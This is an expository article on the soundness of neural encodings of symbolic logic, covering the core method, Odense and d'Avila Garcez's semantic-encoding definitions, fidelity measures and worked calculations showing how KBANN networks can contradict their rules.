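# Soundness of neural encodings of symbolic knowledge

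## Logical knowledge, neural networks and the question of soundness

Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic logic, in which people write down what they know as explicit rules. One of its oldest techniques is to encode rules in a network. An engineer who knows some regularities of a task can set the network's weights so that it computes with those rules from the start, or add the rules to the training objective, which then penalises outputs that break them. Researchers hope that both methods will speed up learning and produce outputs that respect constraints the data alone might not teach.

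When a network with rules encoded in this way gives correct answers, its accuracy does not show whether it used the rules to get them. The network may have picked up a regularity in the training data that happens to yield the same answers, training may have erased the rules, or the network may satisfy every rule while the rules' terms have the wrong meaning in it. Part of the question can be answered by proof, namely whether what the network settles on corresponds to what the rules entail. An encoding is *sound* if someone has proved this correspondence.

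Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation* (*Artificial Intelligence*), claim that an unsound encoding "may exacerbate" a familiar fault of trained networks, which is reaching the right answer for the wrong reason. They infer this from other researchers' results on reasoning shortcuts, which are solutions that predict labels correctly and satisfy the rules but give the rules' terms the wrong meaning. According to those results, certain encoding methods will inevitably reach high accuracy through such shortcuts under some circumstances. Odense and d'Avila Garcez add that a network that learns its concepts from confounding factors will generalise badly and be hard to interpret. However, they do not compare a sound and an unsound encoding on the same task, and a shortcut is evidence for their claim only if a sound encoding would have prevented the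 shortcut or made it rarer. The claim is therefore a hypothesis, and testing it requires some logic and a little arithmetic about networks.

### A small knowledge base

Propositional logic starts from *atoms*, statements that are true or false and have no further logical structure. Let A stand for "it is raining", B for "the sprinkler is on" and C for "the grass is wet", and take three rules:

- C if A
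- C if B
- A

The third is a fact because it has no condition. Together, the sentences form a *knowledge base*, which is a set of sentences that someone takes as true.

A truth assignment gives each atom the value true or false, so three atoms allow eight assignments. A *logical model* of a knowledge base is an assignment that makes every sentence in it true ("logical" distinguishes it from a trained model). Only two of the eight assignments are logical models here, and both make A and C true but differ on B. A knowledge base *entails* a sentence if the sentence is true in every one of its logical models. These rules therefore entail that the grass is wet, but they entail neither that the sprinkler is on nor that it is off.

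The three rules also form a *logic program*, a set of rules of the form "head if body", where the head is an atom and the body is a conjunction of atoms or negated atoms, possibly an empty one. What makes logic programs convenient is that one can run them forwards. The consequence operator of a program P, written $T_P$, takes a truth assignment and returns the heads of all rules whose bodies that assignment satisfies. Every other atom comes out false. Write an assignment as the set of atoms it makes true, and begin with the empty set:

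- $T_P(\emptyset) = \{A\}$, because only the fact has a body that holds when everything is false.
- $T_P(\{A\}) = \{A, C\}$, because the fact yields A again and the first rule now yields C.
- $T_P(\{A, C\}) = \{A, C\}$, and further applications change nothing.

An assignment that the operator returns unchanged is a *fixed point*. Antić (2023) recalls in *Sequential decomposition of propositional logic programs* that, for programs without negation, this procedure always leads to the least logical model, whose true atoms are also true in every other logical model. So for single atoms, running the rules forwards gives the same result as checking entailment.

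The other logical model, {A, B, C}, makes all three sentences true but is not a fixed point. Applying $T_P$ to it removes B, since no rule has B as its head. Antić distinguishes the two notions and calls the fixed points *supported models*. Odense and d'Avila Garcez reserve the phrase "model of a logic program" for supported models, and on that reading the weather program has exactly one, with the sprinkler off. Soundness depends on which reading is used. A network that settles with B false matches the program on the supported reading. On the classical reading, it represents only one of the two logical models, and concluding from it that the sprinkler is off would go beyond what the rules entail.

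Some programs have no fixed point. For example, the single rule "A if not A" flips A between false and true forever. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) point out that programs without cycles always reach a fixed point, but programs with cycles may not. Proofs about networks that compute $T_P$ therefore usually assume that $T_P$ converges.

### The same rules as a network

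An artificial neuron is a small numerical function. It multiplies each incoming value by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant called the *bias*, and passes the total through an activation function $g$:

$$x_i' = g\Big(\sum_j w_{ji}x_j + b_i\Big)$$

Here $x_j$ is the current value of neuron $j$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight on the connection from $j$ to $i$, and $b_i$ is the bias of neuron $i$. If $g$ is the step function, the neuron's new value is 1 when the total is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, is a smooth curve between 0 and 1, which suits training methods that follow the slope of an error. The network's *state* is the list of all its neurons' values at one moment. The network is in a *stable state* when further updates no longer change those values.

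Odense and d'Avila Garcez build the three rules into a network of four step neurons: one each for A, B and C, and a hidden neuron h between them. Connections of weight 1 run from A to h, from B to h and from h to C. A has a bias of 1, which switches it on at every update and so represents the fact. The other three biases are −1. B has no incoming connections, so it switches off and stays off. At each update, h switches on if A or B was on before the update, and C takes the previous value of h. Starting with every neuron at 0, the network runs as follows.

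| Update | State (A, B, h, C) | Atoms that come out true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | none |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | A |
| 2 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | A |
| 3 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | A, C |
| 4 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | A, C |

One application of $T_P$ takes two updates, because the effect of a rule has to pass through h. The starting state does not affect the outcome. Odense and d'Avila Garcez begin their own calculation with B and C on and the other two neurons off, and arrive at (1, 0, 1, 1) after two updates. Any feed-forward network (one whose connections form no loops) settles layer by layer. Here, A and B stop changing after the first update, h after the second, and C after the third.

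The state (1, 0, 1, 1) represents facts about rain only under an *encoding map*, a rule that fixes which truth assignments a given state stands for. The table uses the simplest one, the *neurons-as-atoms* reading, which pairs each atom with a single neuron and takes 1 as true and 0 as false. Hidden neurons such as h stand for no atom. On this reading the stable state is {A, C}, the fixed point of the program. The reading needs a neuron for every atom, which is feasible in a small propositional problem. First-order logic, whose sentences generalise over all the objects in a domain, can have infinitely many atoms, and the reading then fails.

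A network this small can also be deliberately altered to give right answers for the wrong reason. Suppose we cut the connection from h to C and raise the bias of C from −1 to 1. The altered network still settles with A and C on and B off, so all its answers about the weather program are correct, but C no longer depends on anything. Inspecting the settled values of A, B and C cannot tell the two networks apart, because they are the same in both. The difference appears when we remove the fact from the program by changing the bias of A to −1 in both networks. The original then settles with all three atoms false, which is the fixed point of the two remaining rules, while the altered network still has C on, meaning that the grass is wet.

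### Strong and soft encodings

The four-neuron network is a *strong encoding*, meaning that its designers wrote the knowledge directly into the architecture and the weights. Such a network lends itself to proof because its designer knows every weight. The history of the field shows that not all strong encodings come with soundness proofs, although d'Avila Garcez and Odense write that they do. A soundness proof also covers only the network as built. The knowledge may fade once training begins to change the weights, and d'Avila Garcez and Odense concede that no mathematical guarantee prevents this.

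A *soft encoding* adds the knowledge as a loss term, or as a circuit on top of the network, and relies on training to find weights that satisfy it. Say a network gives A a probability of 0.9 and C a probability of 0.3. If the two are independent, the network breaks the rule "C if A" with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the loss term pushes the weights to lower this probability. Because the rules apply throughout training, they are less likely to be lost, and where the data contradict a rule, training can find a compromise. However, the finished network often satisfies the rules only approximately. The rule also does not determine which correction is right, since the penalty in the example falls whether the network raises the probability of C or lowers that of A.

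### What "sound" means for a translation

In logic, a proof system is *sound* if every sentence it proves from a knowledge base is entailed by that knowledge base, and *complete* if it proves every sentence that the knowledge base entails. The two properties are independent, so a system can be sound and still be useless because it proves nothing.

Under the logician's definition, a network would be sound if it yielded only conclusions that its rules entail, so a network could be sound while yielding hardly any conclusions. Neurosymbolic researchers usually mean something stronger. In *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025) announce a proof of equivalence between logical formulas and a network, and in the same sentence call it a proof that the translation from formulas to networks is sound. Soundness in this sense is a full correspondence, so it also includes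 what logicians call completeness. It holds only relative to a stated encoding map and a stated semantics, for the reason shown by the sprinkler example.

"Unsound" is a looser word, because it can describe either a network that demonstrably departs from its rules or one that may match its rules but that nobody has yet proved sound. The claim about wrong reasons is much more plausible for the first kind, since a missing proof does not change how a network behaves.

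### Where the technique comes from

Treating neurons as logical devices is as old as artificial neural networks. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that simple threshold neurons can compute "and", "or" and "not", and that networks of them can reproduce the behaviour of any finite-state machine. According to Bader and Hitzler's survey, *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, the topic then drew little attention for decades. In 1994 Steffen Hölldobler and Yvonne Kalinke proposed what became known as the *core method*, which takes a propositional logic program and constructs a threshold network that computes its operator $T_P$. They wanted fast parallel inference, and the method involved no learning. KBANN, which Towell and Shavlik described in the same year, wrote if-then rules into a feed-forward network as a starting point for training, but had no soundness proof. CILP,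 which d'Avila Garcez and Zaverucha published in 1999, adapted the core method to sigmoid-type neurons so that backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, could refine a network that began as a provable encoding.

Hölldobler and Kalinke's network has three layers, with an input neuron for each atom, a hidden neuron for each rule and an output neuron for each atom. A hidden neuron activates when the body of its rule holds, and then activates the output neuron for the rule's head. The weather program needs three neurons in each layer. When the input makes every atom false, the output is {A}. Recurrent connections copy the output back to the input, so the second pass gives {A, C}, and the third gives {A, C} again. Each pass applies $T_P$ once. For programs that meet certain syntactic restrictions, the recurrent network settles in a state that corresponds to the meaning of the program.

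The hidden layer is necessary because, as Bader and Hitzler report, networks with only an input and an output layer cannot implement every program. The rules "E if A and B" and "E if C and D" show why. Without hidden neurons, the weights from A and B to E must add up to at least the threshold of E, and so must the weights from C and D. But the weights from A and C must add up to less than the threshold, and so must those from B and D. The first two requirements make the sum of all four weights at least twice the threshold, while the last two make it less than twice the threshold, so no weights can satisfy all four.

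Computing $T_P$ is a stricter requirement than settling on its fixed point, because the network has to agree with the operator on every assignment. The altered weather network fails at the first step, when all three atoms are false, because $T_P$ returns A alone but the network also switches on C.

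## When a network counts as encoding a knowledge base

The altered weather network settles on the right answers without computing the program's operator, so whether it encodes the program depends on what an encoding has to get right. Under the definition Odense and d'Avila Garcez propose, only the states a network ends up in matter. Applying this definition requires choosing how to read a state, which states to read, and how to combine the readings.

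### Reading a network that never comes to rest

The logical models of the knowledge base "A if and only if B" are the assignments that give A and B the same value. Odense and d'Avila Garcez encode this knowledge base in two neurons with step activations, one per atom. Each neuron has a bias of 2, a connection of weight −1 to itself and a connection of weight −1.5 from the other neuron. The network has only four states, so a table can list everything it does.

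| State (A, B) | Total at A | Total at B | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 2 − 1 = 1 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | (0, 0) |

From any starting state, the network ends up alternating between (1, 1) and (0, 0). It therefore has no stable state, but both of these states are logical models of the knowledge base. The other two states break the rule, and the network never returns to them.

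The encoding map $i$ assigns a set of truth assignments to each state, because the language may contain atoms for which the network has no neuron. For example, the state (0, 1) represents every assignment that makes A false and B true, whatever the value of a third atom C. The map must also ignore hidden neurons, so two states that differ only in their hidden neurons represent the same set. Another setting, the *computation time*, is the number of updates in one step. It is 2 for the four-neuron weather network because one application of $T_P$ takes two updates.

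Only a network's *limit states*, written $X_{\inf}$, count towards the encoding. In a network with finitely many states, these are the states to which some run returns infinitely often. They include stable states and every state on a loop. In energy-based networks, the limit states are minima of an energy function. Odense and d'Avila Garcez motivate including loops with the Necker cube, a line drawing that viewers see alternately as projecting towards them and away from them. Both ways of seeing it are valid. The definition requires a network to approach its limit states from every starting state, which leaves chaotic networks for future work.

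Finally, an *aggregation function* combines the sets that belong to the limit states into a single set of assignments:

$$\mathcal{M}_N = \mathrm{Agg}\big(\{\,i(x) : x \in X_{\inf}\,\}\big)$$

In the two-neuron network, the right function is the union, which yields all the assignments in which A and B have the same truth value. The intersection, as d'Avila Garcez and Odense note, would produce an inconsistency, since no assignment makes A both true and false.

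Intersection suits networks in which a single state represents only part of an assignment. Odense and d'Avila Garcez give an example with four objects, a to d, and two properties, $R_1$ and $R_2$. In the knowledge base, an object has $R_1$ if and only if it has $R_2$, and a, b and c have $R_1$ but d does not. Two neurons encode an object, with (1, 1) for a, (1, 0) for b, (0, 1) for c and (0, 0) for d, and they keep their initial values. Two more neurons, one for each property, switch on if at least one of the first two is on. Each of the four stable states therefore specifies the properties of one object and corresponds to the set of all assignments that give that object those properties. Only one assignment belongs to all four sets, and it is the only logical model of the knowledge base. The union of the sets contains every assignment that is correct about at least one object.

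### Neural models and semantic encodings

Let $\mathcal{M}_L$ be the set of logical models of a knowledge base L. Odense and d'Avila Garcez call a network a *neural model* of L if

$$\emptyset \subset \mathcal{M}_N \subseteq \mathcal{M}_L.$$

A neural model is a *semantic encoding* of L if, in addition, for every knowledge base L′,

$$L \models L' \iff \mathcal{M}_N \subseteq \mathcal{M}_{L'}.$$

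A network *accepts* a sentence if the sentence is true in every assignment in $\mathcal{M}_N$. The first condition guarantees that the network accepts everything L entails, because a sentence that is true throughout $\mathcal{M}_L$ is true throughout any subset of it. The requirement that $\mathcal{M}_N$ is not empty prevents a network from meeting this condition trivially. If the limit states contradict one another and the aggregation is an intersection, $\mathcal{M}_N$ is empty, and the empty set is a subset of every $\mathcal{M}_L$. The second condition adds that the network accepts nothing beyond what L entails.

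A network can meet the first condition and fail the second. Let L contain only "A or B", and take two neurons that each have a bias of 1 and no connections. Both switch on and stay on, so the only stable state is (1, 1). This state satisfies "A or B", which makes the network a neural model of L. But the network also accepts A and B individually, and L entails neither, since one of its three logical models makes A false and another makes B false.

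The problem is solved if each neuron has a bias of 0, a connection of weight 1 to itself and a connection of weight −1 from the other. The states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) then do not change, while (0, 0) leads to (1, 1). The three limit states are the three logical models of L, and under union the network accepts "A or B" without accepting either atom. However, no single run shows this. A run that starts at (1, 0) stays there, and an observer who took the final state as the network's conclusion would infer that A is true and B is false. To use such a network for inference, one has to collect its limit states, or at least enough of them to find a counterexample.

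In logical terms, a neural model is complete but may be unsound, while a semantic encoding is complete and sound. Odense and d'Avila Garcez extend semantic encoding to classes of networks. A class is *semantically equivalent* to a logical system if every knowledge base of the system has a semantic encoding in the class and every network in the class encodes some knowledge base.

Proofs usually establish that $\mathcal{M}_N = \mathcal{M}_L$, which implies the second condition. If the language has finitely many atoms, the converse also holds. If $\mathcal{M}_N$ left out a logical model, the network would accept the sentence that describes exactly the assignments in $\mathcal{M}_N$, although L does not entail it. In first-order logic the equality can be impossible. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a knowledge base with an infinite logical model has arbitrarily large logical models, and together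 these are too many to form a set. Since $\mathcal{M}_N$ is a set, it can at best contain enough of them to determine what L entails.

### One network, two verdicts

The definition does not fix the semantics. Odense and d'Avila Garcez treat a logical system as a language together with a collection of interpretations, each of which makes whole knowledge bases true or false. Changing what counts as a logical model can therefore change whether a network encodes a knowledge base, even if the network, map and aggregation stay the same.

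For example, the weather network is a semantic encoding of its program on the supported reading, but only a neural model on the classical reading, because it also accepts "not B", which the three sentences do not entail.

The extra conclusion appears because the supported reading replaces "if" with "if and only if". An atom is true if and only if some rule with that atom as its head has a satisfied body. Classical logic would need a longer knowledge base to express the same content: "A", "not B" and "C if and only if A or B". The network is a semantic encoding of that longer knowledge base on the classical reading. This is harmless if the engineer means the rules as a complete account of the situation. But if the engineer had no information about the sprinkler, the network still represents it as definitely off.

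Holding the inputs fixed does not remove the effect. Suppose that A and B keep whatever values a user gives them, as inputs do in most feed-forward networks. The network now has four stable states, one for each pair of input values, and C is on exactly when A or B is on. The rules "C if A" and "C if B" have five classical models. The network has no stable state for the fifth, in which the grass is wet although it is not raining and the sprinkler is off. In every stable state, therefore, wet grass implies rain or a sprinkler, which the rules do not entail. Odense and d'Avila Garcez prove more generally that a feed-forward network computes whether a formula φ holds of its input if and only if it is a semantic encoding of "α if and only if φ", where α is the atom for the output.

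Under the supported reading, the definition also has the odd consequence that the weather program does not entail the program consisting only of its own fact, "A". This one-line program has no rule for C, so its only supported model is {A}, while the weather program's supported model is {A, C}. To test whether "it is raining" is true in the network's settled state, one has to evaluate "A" as an ordinary sentence rather than as a program.

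The altered weather network, in which C is on regardless of everything else, also meets the definition. It has the same stable state as the original, so the same map gives it the same $\mathcal{M}_N$, and it is a semantic encoding of the program on the supported reading. A network can therefore meet the definition by reaching the right answers without following the program's rules. Only the original network agrees with $T_P$ at every step. Odense and d'Avila Garcez use this agreement as a sufficient condition in a general theorem about logic programs, but they do not require it of every encoding. A soundness proof that works by showing this agreement therefore establishes more than the definition requires.

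### Maps that prove too much

So far the encoding map $i$ has been the obvious one. If the only restriction on $i$ is that it ignores hidden neurons, any network with a single stable state encodes any consistent knowledge base, so the weather network would encode the rules of chess. This is because $i$ can send the stable state to $\mathcal{M}_L$ and every other state anywhere, which gives $\mathcal{M}_N = \mathcal{M}_L$.

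Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare this to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that a physical system's states can always be matched to those of an arbitrary automaton so that the system implements it. Their later paper adds John Searle's version, in which the wall behind him implements WordStar, an early word processor, and a large enough wall implements any program. Searle was arguing against the theory that the mind is a computation, since computing cannot be what distinguishes brains from other objects if walls compute too.

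d'Avila Garcez and Odense also mention a simple network that implements either "or" or "and", depending on how one groups its states. A single neuron is enough to see how this can happen. Suppose it switches on only if both of its inputs are on. If "on" means true, the neuron computes "and". If "on" means false, its output is false only when both inputs are false, so it computes "or".

Neurons-as-atoms maps rule out the one-line construction. They tie each atom to a single neuron, so a stable state fixes the truth value of every atom that has a neuron, and a network with a single stable state can no longer encode "A or B". But they still allow the reversed reading of the "and" neuron and maps that swap two atoms. For example, if neuron B stands for wet grass and neuron C for the sprinkler, the weather network settles on rain, a running sprinkler and dry grass. A proof about meaning therefore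 has to specify one map rather than just a family of maps.

Distributed-atoms maps are looser. Some neurons determine which atoms a state is about, and others give the truth values, as in the example with four objects. Two different atoms may share a pattern or a truth-value neuron, but not both, so the atoms can outnumber the neurons and can even be infinitely many. d'Avila Garcez and Odense describe a network that receives two images of handwritten digits and outputs whether the first digit is smaller. The pixels identify the pair of images, and the output neuron gives the truth value of "x < y" for that pair. The intersection over all possible inputs is one complete interpretation of "<", though not necessarily the correct one. The objects of the logic are the images themselves, which leaves little room for arbitrary choices in the map.

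Many maps belong to neither family, and there is no general rule for which of them to admit. For example, a network in which neuron A keeps its value and neuron B copies A has the stable states (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it encodes "A if and only if B" when each neuron stands for the atom of the same name. A second network can store the same information in a neuron p that holds the value of A and a neuron q that is on when A and B differ. In this network, p keeps its value and q always switches off. Odense and d'Avila Garcez prove that an encoding carries over between two networks if their states correspond one to one and continue to correspond after each update, provided that the translated map is also admissible. Here the translated map makes B true when exactly one of p and q is on, so it is not a neurons-as-atoms map. An observer who took q for B would instead find that the network accepts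 "not B". Whether the second network encodes the rule therefore depends on whether one admits the translated map.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez mention further possible constraints, such as continuity, so that a small change in the state produces a small change in the interpretation. They leave the choice of constraints to the context. They also look to philosophers' replies to Searle. Some replies require physical states to carry information about the outside world, and others require the parts of the system to be related in the way the parts of the computation are. Odense and d'Avila Garcez are particularly interested in a third reply, which requires the computation to benefit the organism. By analogy, a network's encoding would be meaningful if it affects how well the network can learn its dataset. They concede that nobody has yet stated general conditions for this.

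Even with such conditions, usefulness would probably not settle what a neuron means. Odense and d'Avila Garcez point out that concepts with an unintended meaning can still improve training performance.

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what trained networks compute, faces a similar problem. One of its standard notions is *causal abstraction*, in which researchers align parts of a network with the variables of a proposed algorithm, change those parts, and check whether the network then behaves as the algorithm predicts. This test is more demanding than comparing settled states. With the obvious alignment, the altered weather network would fail it, because C stays on when A and B are off. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that causal abstraction also becomes trivial if the alignment map can be arbitrarily powerful.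 Under assumptions the paper describes as reasonable, such maps can match any neural network to any algorithm.

The definition of causal abstraction does not require linear maps, but most interpretability papers use them on the hypothesis that networks represent features linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy without the linearity constraint. The constraint also has a drawback, because no linear reading of p and q recovers B in the recoded network.

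In both fields, a match between a network and a set of rules is informative only given an assumption about how the network stores information. Engineers who build a strong encoding make that assumption in advance, since they choose the map and then derive the weights from it. Researchers who search a trained network for a map lack this safeguard, and if the map is very flexible, a match may result more from the map than from the network.

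### Fidelity

Trained networks often satisfy a knowledge base only approximately, so Odense and d'Avila Garcez also define a *fidelity measure*, which maps a network (with its encoding map and aggregation function) and a knowledge base to a number from 0 to 1. The number is 1 if and only if the network is a neural model of the knowledge base. The definition sets no other conditions, because different methods use different measures. One common measure compares fuzzy truth values with the values the knowledge base requires. Another, for networks with random outputs, is the long-run probability that the network is in a state that satisfies the knowledge base.

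Odense and d'Avila Garcez illustrate the probabilistic measure with a network that has one input, x, and two outputs, $y_1$ and $y_2$. The input is on half the time, and the outputs are independent given x. The knowledge base requires exactly one output to be on.

| Input | P($y_1$ on) | P($y_2$ on) | Both on | Both off | Exactly one on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
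| x = 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Average | | | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.63 |

The fidelity is 0.63. The journal article gives 0.37, but that is the probability that the network violates the knowledge base (0.16 + 0.21).

A fidelity of 1 shows that a network is a neural model, but not that it is a semantic encoding. The network whose only stable state is (1, 1) has a fidelity of 1 for "A or B", even though the network also accepts A and B separately. d'Avila Garcez and Odense suggest another score that would register the difference: 1 minus the Hausdorff distance between $\mathcal{M}_N$ and $\mathcal{M}_L$, which is the greatest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. If the distance between two assignments is the share of atoms on which they differ, the logical model that makes only A true is 0.5 from the network's single assignment. No member of either set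 is further from the other set, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. But this score does not fit their definition of fidelity, which requires a value of 1 for every neural model.

A network with random outputs may also be unable to reach a fidelity of 1, because every state with a positive long-run probability is a limit state. If sigmoid neurons supply the output probabilities, these lie strictly between 0 and 1, so every combination of outputs can occur. Such a network is not a neural model of any knowledge base that excludes a combination. Training can bring this kind of soft encoding close to being a neural model by making the excluded combinations rare, but it cannot eliminate them.

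Classification accuracy is a fidelity measure too. Odense and d'Avila Garcez turn a labelled dataset into a knowledge base by writing a sentence for each example that states its label. A classifier that labels every training example correctly then has a fidelity of 1 to the training set. A classifier that recognised cows by the grass behind them would also have a fidelity of 1, provided that the grass predicted the label throughout the training data.

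## KBANN and rules written into a network without a proof

Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, also judged their system, KBANN, by its accuracy on labelled data. They wanted to start from an expert's rough rules and correct them using examples, a line of work that Mooney and Shavlik later reviewed as theory refinement. Rules that serve only as a starting point do not need a perfect translation, and KBANN did well in experiments. But simple arithmetic shows that its networks can contradict their rules even before training.

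### From rules to layers

KBANN accepts propositional rules in which no atom depends on itself, directly or through other rules. The network's inputs are the features of an example, its outputs are the final conclusions, and each intermediate conclusion has a hidden neuron. Unlike a core-method network, a KBANN network has enough layers to apply a whole chain of rules in one pass.

Every connection that comes from a rule has the same strength, ω. An atom in the body of a rule gets a weight of ω, and a negated atom gets −ω. The neurons use the sigmoid function, so their values never quite reach 0 or 1. An "and" neuron, which should switch on when a whole body holds, and an "or" neuron, which should switch on when at least one of its inputs is true, differ only in their biases:

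$$b_{\text{and}} = -\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\omega, \qquad b_{\text{or}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\omega$$

P is the number of non-negated atoms in the body. Towell and Shavlik subtract the biases, so they print both with the opposite sign. They usually set ω to 4, which they found to work well in practice.

In their example, "A if B and C and D and not E", the total at A is 12 − 10 = 2 when B, C and D are 1 and E is 0, and the sigmoid turns this into 0.88. If exactly one of the four conditions fails, the total is −2 and the output is 0.12. An "or" neuron also outputs 0.88 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, and 0.12 when all of them are 0.

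If an atom has several rules, KBANN gives each rule with more than one condition its own "and" neuron and connects these to an "or" neuron for the atom. Without this step, several partly satisfied rules could together switch the atom on, for the same reason that a network without hidden neurons cannot implement every program.

Because the rules may be incomplete, KBANN also adds input neurons for features that an expert considers relevant and, on request, spare hidden neurons. It adds any missing connections between neighbouring levels with weight zero, then adds a small random number to every weight and bias. These additions hardly affect the initial outputs, but they allow the network to learn conditions that the rules omit during training.

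Backpropagation then adjusts the weights. The outputs of a network built from rules start close to 0 or 1, even when they are wrong. Under the usual squared error, the correction at an output neuron with value $a$ and target $d$ is proportional to $(d-a)\,a(1-a)$, which is close to zero for such outputs. Towell and Shavlik therefore switched to the cross-entropy error, for which the correction is proportional to $d-a$, and found that both training time and generalisation improved.

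### The DNA experiments

The main test was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes. The data consisted of 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 nucleotides (DNA letters) long. A colleague derived 14 rules from the biological literature. Under these rules, a promoter needs a suitable "conformation" and two contact sites. A sequence has a contact site if, for example, it contains the letters TTGAC starting 36 places before the gene. The rules were so strict that none of the 53 promoters satisfied them.

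A second task concerned splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts superfluous stretches out of a gene's sequence. The network had to classify the middle of a 60-letter sequence as the start of such a stretch, the end of one, or neither.

| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 106 | 3,190 |
| Rules alone | recognise no promoter | classify 61% of examples correctly |
| KBANN against an ordinary network, few training examples | error rate about 20 points lower | error rate about 20 points lower |
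| KBANN against an ordinary network, largest training set | error rate about 4 points lower | error rate 2 points higher |

On promoters, KBANN also beat five other algorithms that learn from examples alone. Towell and Shavlik left out one sequence at a time, trained on the other 105, and repeated this with eleven orderings of the data and ten sets of initial weights, for a total of 11,660 networks. They counted a sequence as an error only if a method misclassified it in most of the eleven orderings, which lowers every method's error count. In a separate test with 80 training sequences, KBANN had an error rate of 7.5%, compared with 14.2% for FOCL, a system that revises rules symbolically.

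The gain was largest when data were scarce. KBANN needed about 15 promoter sequences to come within five points of its final error rate, while an ordinary network needed more than 50. Towell and Shavlik attribute the weaker result on splice junctions partly to the sparseness of the rules. They also suggest that the rules may keep a network from reaching a very different solution that plenty of data would support.

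Towell and Shavlik then asked why the rules helped on promoters. Networks with KBANN's layout but random weights did no better than ordinary ones, so the layout alone was not the reason. The initial weights might also have helped by directing training towards relevant features, which would reduce the effect of spurious correlations. They could not devise a direct test of this, so they instead connected the hidden neurons of ordinary networks only to the inputs that the rules mention. These networks did worse than fully connected ones. They did better than fully connected ones once 5% of the missing connections were restored, and did best at 15%, though still significantly worse than KBANN. Towell and Shavlik concluded that the layout and the weights work together.

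They thought that encoded rules would protect a network from spurious correlations, which is the opposite of the worry about unsound encodings. However, the test sequences came from the same collection as the training sequences, so high test accuracy does not rule out that the network relied on an association found throughout that collection.

Good accuracy does not indicate a faithful translation either. When Towell and Shavlik corrupted the promoter rules, KBANN kept its advantage over ordinary networks even after they added one irrelevant condition for every two in the original rules. It lost the advantage only when they inverted about 30% of the conditions or deleted more than about 10% of the rules. A system that tolerates this much error in its rules would probably also tolerate some error in how it encodes them.

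### How near misses add up

Towell and Shavlik state that, before training, a network makes the same classifications as its rules. They give an intuitive argument and refer to Towell's 1991 thesis, *Symbolic Knowledge and Neural Networks*, for full proofs. In the intuitive argument, a neuron sends nearly 1 when it is on and nearly 0 when it is off. With ω = 4, these values are 0.88 and 0.12 in the cases closest to the borderline, and the 0.12s from several off neurons can add up.

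Suppose an atom has several rules, each with exactly one unmet condition. No rule is satisfied, so the atom should be false. Each "and" neuron still sends about 0.119 to the "or" neuron, whose total input is 4 × 0.119 × (number of rules) − 2.

| Rules that lack one condition | Total at the "or" neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.52 | 0.18 |
| 3 | −0.57 | 0.36 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.48 |
| 5 | +0.38 | 0.59 |
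| 10 | +2.77 | 0.94 |

If an output above 0.5 counts as true, five near misses are enough to produce a false conclusion. Ten near misses give the "or" neuron a higher output than a single satisfied rule does alone. The satisfied rule's "and" neuron outputs 0.88, which brings the "or" neuron to 0.82.

The network can also make the opposite mistake and compute a true conclusion as false. A rule with five intermediate conclusions in its body has a bias of −18. If all five are true but have activations of 0.88, the net input is 17.62 − 18 = −0.38, and the output is 0.41. Even short rules fail in a long enough chain. With two conditions per rule and all inputs true, the outputs at successive levels are 0.88, 0.74 and 0.48, so the third level comes out false. Therefore, no proof can show that KBANN's translation is correct for all rule sets at ω = 4.

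The promoter rules narrowly escape the near-miss problem, because none of their atoms has more than four rules. The splice-junction rules seem not to escape it. One of them recognises a boundary from a nine-letter pattern, provided that there is no "stop" signal just before it. A sequence with TCAG immediately before the boundary and GTAAGT immediately after satisfies this rule, because it matches the pattern and contains no stop signal. But three of the nine stop rules lack only one letter, which raises the stop neuron's output to about 0.37. Two places in the pattern also accept either of two letters, and if "or" neurons represent these places, each outputs 0.88 instead of 1. The total input to the boundary neuron is then about −0.42 and its output about 0.40, below the threshold of 0.5 that Towell and Shavlik used. This result is calculated from their published rules with ω = 4 throughout;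 they do not report it. It would have made little difference to their accuracy figures, because the rules found only 3% of these boundaries.

### When the label hides the mistake

A mistake in the initial network matters less if training removes it, and whether that happens depends on the labels.

Suppose a hospital has five rules for diagnosing an infection, each of which requires a positive laboratory test and one of five symptoms. A patient with all five symptoms but no positive test misses every rule by one condition, so KBANN's initial output is 0.59, "infected". Suppose also that the training data come from an outbreak in which nearly all patients with these symptoms were infected, whatever their test result. This patient is then labelled "infected", and the output error is 1 − 0.59 = 0.41. If the five "and" neurons had sent 0, as the rules require, the output would have been 0.12 and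 the error 0.88. Training therefore has less than half as much error from which to correct the rules' failure to cover such patients.

The update also strengthens the connections from the five rules to the output neuron, so near misses count for more the next time. Backpropagation changes each of these connections in proportion to the error times the value the connection carries, here 0.41 × 0.12 ≈ 0.05. If the "and" neurons had sent exactly 0, the connections would not have changed. After the outbreak, when the symptoms no longer indicate this infection, the network will still diagnose it in patients whose tests are negative.

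With the opposite label, the error would be 0.59 instead of 0.12, so training would work against the mistake. The fault therefore persists mainly where the training data happen to agree with it, and there it can't be detected from accuracy on those data. This is one way an unsound encoding could make right answers for wrong reasons more common.

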